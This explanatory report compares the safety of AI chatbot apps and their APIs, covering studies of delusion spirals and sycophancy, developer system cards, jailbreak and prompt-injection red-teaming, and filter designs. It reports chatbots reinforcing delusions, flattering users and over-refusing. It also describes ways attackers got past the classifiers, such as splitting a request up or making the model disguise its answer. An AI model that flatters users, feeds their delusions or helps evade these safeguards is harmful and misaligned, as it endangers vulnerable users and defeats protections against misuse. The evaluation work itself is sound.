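Some of the harm that worries lawmakers develops without an attacker. A user may start with an odd idea, and over many messages the chatbot may encourage a delusion. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users of the ChatGPT app face the same risk that researchers measure through the API.

They took 14 opening messages from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, on themes such as vaccine conspiracies, signs of mania and pseudoscience. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be drawn into delusional thinking. Each opening message was used with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the app and the API, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the app, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

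Two assistants graded each turn for four harmful behaviours (flattery, escalation, reinforcing delusions and harmful advice) and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

| | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| GPT-4o, helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 |
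| GPT-5, harmful behaviours | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| GPT-5, helpful behaviours | 5.05 | 3.22 |

For GPT-4o, the app did much better than the API and suggested outside help about 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the app scored slightly worse than the API on harmful behaviour and noticeably worse on helpful behaviour. But the 0.31-point gap in harmful behaviour could easily be due to chance, because its standard error is about 0.8 with 14 conversations in each group. The gap for GPT-4o is more than two and a half times its standard error.

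OpenAI's progress between the two models also seems greater when measured through the API than in the app. GPT-5 showed less than a sixth of GPT-4o's harmful behaviour through the API, but a little under a third in the app. A study that used only the API would therefore have exaggerated the improvement that users experienced.

The graders often disagreed about details. The correlation between the two assistants' scores was 0.41 across individual behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. It was only 0.09 for harmful advice, so the scores in that category deserve little weight. Kirgis and colleagues report that their main findings held with either assistant's grades and with grades from GPT-5.

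OpenAI's documentation describes the GPT-5 API model as the snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time, so the API and the app are more closely matched here than in most comparisons. But the conversations reached the API through OpenRouter, and the app may not always have used the model on its label. OpenAI had said it might move sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this routing applied to the API. If GPT-5 wrote some of the app's answers labelled GPT-4o, that alone could make the app look better.

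The timing within conversations doesn't quite fit that explanation. A router that reacts to alarming messages should help more as a conversation gets worse, but the gap in escalation and reinforcement of delusions was widest near the start and had closed by about turn 15. One assistant noted that GPT-4o in the app recommended professional help in the first five turns and began escalating rapidly after about the seventh. The app would have looked much better in a five-turn test than in a 20-turn test.

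Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's results from mid-August, using the same 14 openings and GPT-5 as the grader. In August, the GPT-5 chat model on the API showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. In October, helpful behaviour predominated by a similar margin, although the API model's name had not changed. Comparing the app with the August API results would have suggested that the app made GPT-5 far safer. Compared with the October API results, the app looks slightly less safe.

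### Tests with tighter controls

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent each question to every app and API within seconds of each other to remove the problem of timing. Their software waited until every session had opened a new chat and loaded the prompt, then submitted all the prompts together. They compared seven models from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps with the closest API versions they could identify. They sent each question five times from fresh browser sessions, with memory off and web search off where possible.

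The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six test general knowledge and reasoning, one tests whether a model makes factual errors or indicates when it lacks an answer, one tests social bias, and one tests sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily with the user. None tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the study can show that an app and an API behave differently, but not which is better at withholding dangerous help.

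On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven models did worse in the app, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The apps were also slightly less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the apps and 96.9% through the APIs.

Rankings changed more than the average gap would suggest. The correlation between the models' app and API rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, it was only 0.11, because the API scores all lay between about 92% and 96%, so tiny changes reordered the models. On the factual test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. An API ranking is a reasonable guide to the apps when the models' scores are far apart, but nearly useless when they are close. Harm rates for well-protected products also tend to be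 close together.

The sycophancy test is the most closely related to safety, and it produced the largest gap. It uses 100 stories in which people ask whether they behaved badly, each with a second version that reverses who was in the wrong. A model is sycophantic if it supports the storyteller in both versions. The table shows how often each model avoided this.

| Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|
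| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 86.6% | 78.8% |

Six of the seven models were more sycophantic in the app. The sycophancy test also accounts for a good part of the overall result. Without it, the average gap across the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points. A wrapper that makes a chatbot friendlier could plausibly also make it more sycophantic, but the study isn't enough to confirm this.

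Wang and colleagues tested whether the apps' system prompts caused the gap. For five of the models, they added publicly circulated versions of those prompts to the start of their API requests. The average absolute gap in accuracy barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The prompts did have some effect on the models, because they lowered the API's consistency to about the level of the apps.

This is fairly good evidence that the public system prompts don't explain the difference, but weaker evidence about the real ones, because the public versions may be incomplete or out of date. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting made no significant difference to accuracy. Changing how long the models could reason mattered in only one of eight trials. Other possible explanations include hidden filters, routing, the software that runs the model, and a different snapshot of the model,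 none of which Wang and colleagues could observe.

### Why the audits disagree

The auditors disagree partly because they measured different things. An app's instructions can make a model warmer and more agreeable while its filters stop more weapons-related requests. Such an app would do worse than the API on Wang and colleagues' sycophancy test and better in an attack test like McGill's. Both results would be correct, and which product is "safer" would depend on whether the user was lonely or malicious.

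Wang and colleagues and the McGill auditors both tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through the app and the API. The app scored 28 points worse on sycophancy, and attacks succeeded four times in the app and once through the API. The sycophancy gap is large, but the difference in attacks could be due to chance. Neither result supports the usual assumption that the company's own app is the safer place to use a model.

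A fifth comparison, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), used personality questionnaires. Across seven models, the API versions gave less hostile answers than the apps, although the researchers thought one might expect the apps to have stricter safeguards. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence of what a model will help a user do.

How much an app can improve on its API also depends on how safe the API already is. GPT-4o behaved badly through the API and most attacks on ChatGPT's API succeeded, so their apps had plenty of room to improve. Only one of 60 attacks on Haiku's API succeeded, so its app could hardly do better. Gemini is an exception, since its API was as permissive as ChatGPT's but its app was no better. Any general claim about apps and APIs has to allow for such differences between companies, and these audits cover only four.

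Outside audits are more reliable when they compare whole apps. Attacks succeeded 40 times out of 60 on Gemini's app and four times on Claude's, a difference too large to be erased by any plausible amount of noise or judge error. Someone worried about this kind of misuse who was choosing between the two free apps in June 2026 could use the result without knowing which layer produced it.

The McGill auditors would find it harder to explain why attacks on ChatGPT's app succeeded less often. If OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-mini through its API, they could attack it there and remove one large difference, but they still couldn't confirm that both routes ran the same snapshot. Any remaining gap could come from the hidden system prompt, a silent filter, the account's history or the broker. Several of these could also act at once, adding to or offsetting each other's effects. Only OpenAI could separate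 them, because only OpenAI can switch the app's safeguards on and off.

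## Developers' tests with and without safeguards

Anthropic can switch its own safeguards on and off, and in June 2026 it published results from doing so. Its products Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run on the same weights, but Fable has extra filters. Anthropic released Mythos to a small group of vetted partners and Fable to everyone. The *System Card* (2026), the kind of test report that accompanies a major release, gives some scores for both products, so readers can compare them knowing that the weights are the same.

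Fable's extra filters look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities and work on building competing frontier models. For cybersecurity, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. At launch, the apps sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 instead, while the API blocked them by default.

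### Three configurations of one model

Anthropic ran its general safety tests on Mythos 5 without these safeguards, on Fable 5 through the API, and on Fable 5 with a near-final version of the system prompt for its web app, claude.ai. The single-message tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. In the longer tests, a Claude model plays a user, following a persona and tactics that policy experts specified. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

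| | Mythos 5, API | Fable 5, API | Fable 5, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra filters | Off | On | On |
| App's system prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 97.09% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 54% | 58% | 96% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 89% | 88% | 96% |

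Mythos gave harmful responses 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.1% for Fable through the API and 1.5% for Fable on claude.ai. These rates are 100% minus the share of harmless responses. The extra filters made no measurable difference, since the first two rates differ by 0.15 points and each has a margin of error of about 0.2. The claude.ai configuration cut Fable's rate by about half.

The filters had little effect because they cover only a few subjects, while the tests include many others, such as suicide, eating disorders, elections and violence. On the subjects the filters do cover, Mythos may already have refused the most obvious requests.

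The system prompt, in contrast, directly addressed faults found in the tests. Anthropic's reviewers read the transcripts and found Mythos suggesting contested substitutes for self-harm and applying diagnoses that users hadn't mentioned. Before release, the company added instructions about both to the claude.ai prompt. It also told the model to withhold drug doses and combinations, even from users who said they wanted to reduce harm.

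The improvement in self-harm conversations is far too large to be due to chance, although the margins of error (14 points on the API and 6 on claude.ai) suggest only about 50 conversations per configuration. The improvement may not carry over fully to other tests, because Anthropic wrote the instructions after seeing how the model failed on these. The model still sometimes described self-harm as an effective way to cope, and the system prompt did less to change that.

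Single-message tests would have shown almost none of this gap. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable scored 99.34% through the API and 99.95% on claude.ai, a difference of 0.6 points rather than 38.

### What the safeguards cost

On claude.ai, refusals of acceptable requests rose from about one in 10,000 to one in 200. The requests were all on sensitive subjects, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

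The over-refusal rate hardly reflects how much the filters inconvenience users, however. When a harmless question sets off a filter and Opus 4.8 answers it, the tester need not count a refusal. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. By August it had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The filter could therefore have frustrated biologists even with an over-refusal rate of 0.01% in June. The June results also describe a wrapper that Fable 5 users no longer had by August.

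Filters can also make a product less capable at legitimate work. TechSpot reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the next versions of the two products, scored 55.8% and 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding. These versions also share weights, so Mythos's looser safeguards are the most likely reason for its five-point lead.

### The September tests

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comes closer to isolating the effect of the system prompt. Anthropic turned off the extra production safeguards for all the general safety tests, then ran the model both through the API without a system prompt and on claude.ai with one.

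| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, filters off | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0% | 0.34% |
| Self-harm conversations handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately | 84% | 100% |
| Election conversations handled appropriately | 90% | 88% |

The harmful-response rate fell from 5.3% to 0.5% without any contribution from the filters. This makes it much more likely that the system prompt also caused most of the improvement in June.

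Through the bare API, the new model gave harmful answers more often than Fable 5 had, but on claude.ai the two models gave them at about the same rate. The decline in safety would therefore have affected only products without instructions like claude.ai's. Anthropic traces most of the gap between the new model and its previous release, Opus 5, to questions about illegal drugs, where the new model tended to refuse the request and then add practical details. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the answers marked as harmful actively discouraged drug use.

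The two system cards are easy to misread together. In June, "Fable 5" meant the product with its filters on, but in September's general safety tests "Fable 5.1" meant claude.ai with its filters off. Anthropic also changed Fable 5's claude.ai score from 98.51% in June to 99.54% in September, while its API score stayed at 96.94%. It attributes such changes to routine updates of its tests. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on claude.ai, which is no improvement on Fable 5's September score. Comparing it with the June score instead would suggest that the new version had cut harmful answers by two-thirds.

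### When the app does worse

As in the outside audits, the app isn't always safer. Sonnet 4.6, an older model in the June tests, handled 92% of child-safety conversations appropriately through the API but only 85% on claude.ai. The margins of error are 3 and 4 points, so chance probably doesn't explain this gap if it is considered on its own, but Anthropic published enough comparisons that one or two could be misleading. On self-harm, the same model scored 74% through the API and 82% on claude.ai, so a system prompt can apparently improve a model's responses on one subject while making them worse on another.

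Election tests show a similar pattern. In these tests, a simulated user tries over several messages to get help with, for example, false information about how to vote. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately in 93% of conversations through the API and 87% on claude.ai. For Haiku 5.5 the figures were 99% and 98%, so the newer model lost little or nothing in the app. The September results for Sonnet 5 were 91% and 87%. The gaps are small, but they suggest that the app's instructions don't always help.

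The effect of a system prompt also depends on the model. On a test of political even-handedness, Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% through the API and 95.7% on claude.ai, while Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% and 99.0%. The app's instructions had less room to improve Sonnet 5.5's score, which was already high without them. They also reversed the models' order on a related measure, how often a model acknowledges opposing views. Sonnet 5.5 did worse than Sonnet 5 through the API (41.4% against 45.7%) but better on claude.ai (60.2% against 52.9%).

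### Cybersecurity

The extra filters were built for cybersecurity, so they should matter most there. In the ExploitBench test, a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and is scored on how many of 16 milestones it reaches. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 averaged more than ten milestones. Anthropic reports that Fable's filters flagged 407 of the 410 attempts.

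This is the closest the June card comes to a test of the cyber filters on fixed weights, but it measures detection and doesn't show how much harm the filters prevented. The first flag came after 27 turns on average, and Anthropic doesn't report how far the attacks had progressed by then. Opus 4.8, which can take over after a flag, averaged 5.6 milestones in its own test.

Anthropic infers from the flags that Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so it publishes no separate capability scores for Fable. If the inference is right, the filters make a large difference, since Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials in a test that involved writing Firefox exploits, and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. But testing Fable directly would give better evidence, because the results would include anything the stronger model contributed before the filter acted.

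Anthropic also tested whether an automated attacker could get past the filters. The attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It had up to 400 turns to direct the target model through a task, and it could go back and try again after a block. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards.

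The drop from 57% to 5% doesn't measure the effect of Fable's filters, because Fable and Opus 4.8 have different weights as well as different wrappers. Fable's underlying model could be better or worse at refusing, and it is certainly more capable. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the 5%, since Anthropic chose tasks that older Opus models could usually complete. The stricter filters probably account for much of the difference. To find out how much, Anthropic would have to run the same attacker against Mythos 5 with no filters, but the section on robustness includes no such result.

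Most of the outside testers attacked a variant of Opus 4.8 with filters very similar to Fable's. These are the main outside results in the June card:

| Tester | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 variant | Two tasks broken in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No successes in 2,000 submissions |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly the Opus 4.8 variant | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
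| ALICE | Opus 4.8 variant | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | No compliance with single harmful requests, even with 30 public jailbreaks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A jailbreak for single requests within hours, and partial success on longer tasks after about two more days |

Results on the variant are only indirect evidence about Fable, because Anthropic trains the first-stage detector separately for each model and Opus 4.8 may respond differently to a request that gets through. Bounty participants had no API access and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, so they faced more obstacles than the automated attacker did.

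The last two rows both concern Fable itself, and their results seem to conflict because the tests used different attacks. The partner used a fixed list of published jailbreaks, so its 0% shows only that Fable resisted known attacks. The institute's experts developed a new jailbreak, but the institute warned against treating the time this took as a measure of Fable's relative robustness, because it was still adapting its methods to long agent tasks.

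In September, outside testers spent more effort on the actual product. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 over about 74 hours and obtained no complete exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers obtained one with the help of a second, weaker model. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5 to Anthropic's own attacker, on a revised set of tasks.

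### When the fallback is the weak point

Some of the September tests switch a single layer on and off. These tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. Anthropic defends against this with detectors, separate from the cyber filters, that inspect such material before the model acts on it.

Gray Swan trained two automated attackers on 40 coding scenarios and gave them 200 attempts at each. The table shows the stronger attacker's results, with extended reasoning turned on for every model.

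| Model | Successful attempts, detectors off | Detectors on | Scenarios broken at least once, detectors off | Detectors on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

The detectors stopped nearly four-fifths of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but only about a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. They made little difference against an attacker with 200 tries, who still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. Anthropic describes this as a stress test and not a realistic threat, because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios.

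In Fable 5.1's tests with the detectors off, the cyber filter sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself. With the weaker attacker, Opus answered 95% of the requests, and all the successes again came through it. The filter was meant to keep attackers from using Fable's hacking skills, but here it passed the user's work to a model that was easier to hijack.

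The zero for Fable may understate its vulnerability. Fable answered only the requests that hadn't set off the cyber filter, and those may have contained weaker attacks. A fair test would send the same requests to Fable with the fallback off. Still, the same pattern appeared in a browser test, where 21 of the 29 successful attacks came from the roughly 16% of attempts that fell back to an Opus model. On a broader prompt-injection benchmark, the fallback made no difference. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus answered and 4 of the 5,471 that Fable answered.

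The safeguards also worked well in the browser test. When Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 in its Cowork product with the safeguards removed, a configuration no customer can use, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. None succeeded with the detectors on and a second classifier checking the agent's actions.

At the June launch, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model. That holds while Fable is answering, but in a June test that tried to draw the products into misuse, more than half of the conversations with Fable fell back to Opus. In September, Anthropic found that falling back caused minor declines on several measures of behaviour because the replacement model was less well aligned. The replacement is also less capable, so it is less useful to someone who wants help with an attack.

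### Publishing both sets of results

In early 2025, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI argued in its paper *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that every developer should test its models before and after adding safeguards and publish both sets of results. According to the paper, results without safeguards indicate how much damage an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model's weights, while results with safeguards indicate whether they work. If a company publishes only the results with safeguards, its product may look safe simply because the model is weak, and the same safeguards might fail on a stronger model.

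FAR.AI illustrated this with a small experiment on four models. It measured their knowledge with harmless-looking chemistry questions, then turned the questions into dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct chemistry answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

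The last three models had similar refusal results, but o1 knew the most, so a failure of its safeguards would matter more. The experiment shows why it is useful to measure both refusals and knowledge. It doesn't compare models with and without safeguards, because FAR.AI had access only to the released products and used the chemistry questions as a stand-in for tests without safeguards.

FAR.AI surveyed what companies published and found that OpenAI gave results both before and after safeguards for o1. Google gave only the results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic gave only those from "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. Even OpenAI's figures don't isolate the effect of a wrapper, because FAR.AI's "before" means before any safety measure, including training, so the two versions of o1 could have different weights. Mistral's AILuminate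 grades with and without output moderation are closer to a test of the wrapper alone.

By 2026 Anthropic was publishing results with and without safeguards, but only for some tests. In June it ran its tests of malicious agents only on Mythos 5, explaining that testing Fable would "conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response". That is a good reason to label the two results separately, but customers who use Fable still need to know how it performs with its safeguards.

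A serious objection to FAR.AI's proposal is that testing a powerful model without safeguards is risky. For security reasons, Anthropic now requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking filters on. The rule reduces the danger of a leak, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's own results from tests without filters. FAR.AI would address the risk by giving government institutes access to unprotected models under strict security.

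Publishing high scores for dangerous abilities might also show criminals which model is worth attacking. At a minimum, FAR.AI would accept a statement of whether the model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance. This would reveal less, but nobody could use it to calculate how much the safeguards reduce harm.

Which model counts as "before safeguards" is also unclear. Mythos 5 lacks Fable's extra filters, but Anthropic still trained it to refuse harmful requests. A version with less of that training completed an average of 67.1% of the steps in a simulated voter-suppression campaign, while the fully trained model refused essentially from the start. Either could serve as the "before" model, and *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticises Anthropic for never clearly defining "low-refusal". Developers could avoid the ambiguity by reporting separate results for the model without refusal training,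 the trained model and the finished product.

Some outsiders may now be able to make part of the comparison themselves, by sending the same requests to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and looking at where the answers differ. The two products, released in November 2026, are again the same model, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic has also published a system card for the pair, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

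## Experiments on filters, system prompts and rewriting

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 switched several filters on and off together. Other experiments keep a model's weights fixed and change one run-time layer at a time. They provide fairly good evidence on filters, mixed evidence on system prompts and very little on rewriting.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In 2025 Anthropic published a filter design called Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the filters should block and allow. The version for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

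To build the filters, Anthropic has a model without refusal training write requests and answers for both sides of the list. Software then translates, paraphrases and disguises these examples, and another model adds its own attacks. Anthropic trains two language models on the results, one to check requests and one to check answers. After every token, the output filter scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold. This lets the app show answers as the model writes them.

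Anthropic measured each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts that attackers had written during a contest against the filters.

| Configuration | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No refusal training, no filters | About 16% |
| Refusal training only | About 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training, input filter and output filter | 0.5% |

The last three rows differ only in their filters, which cut successful attacks from 14% to 0.5%. These prompts were unusual because the attackers had disguised their requests so heavily that even the model without refusal training (first row) gave a detailed harmful answer only about one time in six. Refusal training could do much more against plain requests. Anthropic didn't test the output filter alone, so the last row shows only what it adds to the input filter.

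In the contest, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten. No jailbreak in the 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the filters refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made them impractical for a real product.

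Anthropic then built a less sensitive version of the filter for chemical weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to below 5%. The contest's participants never attacked this version, so the 4,700 hours of human testing and the 0.38-point increase in refusals apply to different filters.

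A fault in the surrounding software made one contest entry appear to beat the filters completely. The fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer.

### The 2026 successor

Attackers later found weaknesses in using separate input and output filters. Some spread a harmful request through a longer, innocent-looking text, and the input filter missed it. Others made the model disguise its answer, so the output filter, which didn't see the request, couldn't recognise the harm. Anthropic made three changes in Constitutional Classifiers++.

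The first was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Reading both made the filter harder to bypass but increased the computation it needed by 50%.

The second change was to check traffic in two stages. One classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to a better one, which needs more computation and decides whether to block them. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads only to a second check. Together with newer classifier models and more efficient software, this cut the computation needed by a factor of 5.4, but the first stage still accounted for about 77% of what remained.

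The third change replaced that first stage with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. At each token, it multiplies numbers the model has already computed by learned weights and adds up the results. Anthropic estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two scores together determine whether the system blocks it.

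Anthropic paid people to attack each system and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
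| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear. The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than it looks from the rates, because the counts are so small. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the first, it would still have about a 15% chance of doing at least this well. The systems also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic doubts that this affected its first comparison much, since its earlier work found that the classifier matters most. Still, these contests don't strictly isolate the filter's effect.

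The improvement in refusals is also smaller than in Anthropic's headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, but Anthropic's newer version of the old design refused only 0.073% of requests, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. These rates include any correct refusals of harmful requests, so the over-refusal rates may be lower.

A test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges gives cleaner evidence for probes. Anthropic adjusted every detector to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations, then compared how many attacks got through. The probe and the Haiku classifier worked better together than either did alone, and better than two separate classifiers. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's, as the formula for correlated failures would predict.

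No contest entry fully defeated the two-stage version, but experts working outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Attacks that get past filters may also produce worse answers. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but only 32.3% and 49% when the questions were put in the form of two of these attacks.

### Two experiments on small open models

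Outside researchers can run cleaner comparisons on models they control, although these models are usually much weaker. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. They asked it how likely a prompt was to be harmful.

They took 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones from public test sets and collected one answer to each from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. They then used these answers to work out how three products would have behaved. The first had no filter, and the second blocked any prompt that Jev scored at 0.5 or more. The third blocked prompts scoring at least 0.9 and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, it let Qwen answer and had Jev check the answer.

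| Configuration | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Selective output review | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The third product's apparently better balance comes mostly from looser thresholds. When the researchers raised the input filter's threshold to 0.765, the filter also refused 4.0% of harmless prompts and let the model answer only 4.6% of harmful ones. Retuning the selective review lowered its share of harmful prompts answered to 3.9%, a difference of about five prompts. In a final check, the researchers chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The best selective policy used no output review, and both products refused 14% of harmless prompts, although the target was at most 10%.

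*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) compared its own safeguards with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding rules around a model. Both ran on Qwen3-4B, and each configuration received 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

| Configuration | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 69.0% | 1.5% |
| With NeMo Guardrails | 52.0% | 0% |
| With SAFESHIELD | 88.0% | 10.5% |

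Qwen blocked fewer harmful prompts with NeMo Guardrails than without it. The toolkit may have weakened Qwen's own refusals by putting instructions around the prompts, but Zhou and colleagues don't investigate the cause. They also configured NeMo, the competing product, themselves, and someone with more experience of it might have got better results.

Both studies probably overstate what a filter would add to a leading model. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused so few prompts that the Jev filter could cut the rate of harmful answers by 71 percentage points. If a model already refuses 97% of the same prompts, a filter can cut that rate by at most three points.

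Public prompts also tend to be easy to recognise. With Jev's input filter, Qwen answered 0.4% of the prompts from AdvBench, a set published in 2023, but 7.5% of XSTest's unsafe questions. SAFESHIELD withheld harmful content on 99.5% of HarmBench's prompts but correctly handled only 81% of the harmful and adversarial cases in its developers' stress test, which reworded some public prompts. Neither experiment included an attacker who adapted to the filter over many tries.

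One of the researchers in the Jev study read 40 of the unfiltered answers to harmful prompts and found that 34 were harmful. If that sample is typical, the model without a filter answered 73% of harmful prompts but gave harmful responses to only about 62%.

### Checking the request or the answer

An input filter can stop a request before the model runs, but it can't take the model's answer into account. Jev scored the question "What is suicide?" at 0.59, high enough for the input filter to block it. Jev scored Qwen's answer at 0.03, so the product with output review let the answer through.

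An output filter checks what the model wrote, but it may lack the context to determine what the text is for. Jev reviewed answers without the questions and blocked 13, six of which the researchers judged safe. An exchange classifier avoids this problem because it processes both the question and the answer.

SAFESHIELD's developers tested all four combinations of their input and output checks on HarmBench's 400 harmful prompts. The table shows the attack success rates.

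| | Output check on | Output check off |
|---|---|---|
| Input check on | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Input check off | 6.75% | 16.5% |

The output check made no measurable difference when the input check was also running, but it stopped more than half of the otherwise successful attacks when the input check was turned off. A developer who tested the output check only in the full product might remove it as useless, and then have no backup when attackers found a way past the input check.

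The output check can also be slow. The full system took an average of 0.3 seconds per harmful prompt, because it rejected most of them before Qwen started writing. Without the input check, the average rose to 4 seconds. Part of that time is spent on an accuracy check that makes the model answer several times and compares the results. Ordinary users would notice a delay longer than 0.3 seconds, because their requests normally pass the input check and go through every later stage.

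Users wait longer if a product holds back each answer until the output filter has finished checking it. Checking the answer as the model writes it avoids this delay, but the user may read the start of a harmful answer before the filter stops it. Image products avoid this problem more easily. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a check on the finished picture before the user sees it.

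A product also has to act on its filter's decisions. In another test, Zhou and colleagues set the input filter to record its decisions without enforcing them, and the share of harmful requests the product stopped fell from 81.5% to 54.0%. A tester who looked only at the filter's log wouldn't have noticed any difference.

### Safety instructions in the system prompt

A system prompt that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may have helped it tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may simply have made it refuse more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* separates these effects with a measure from psychology called d′ ("d-prime"):

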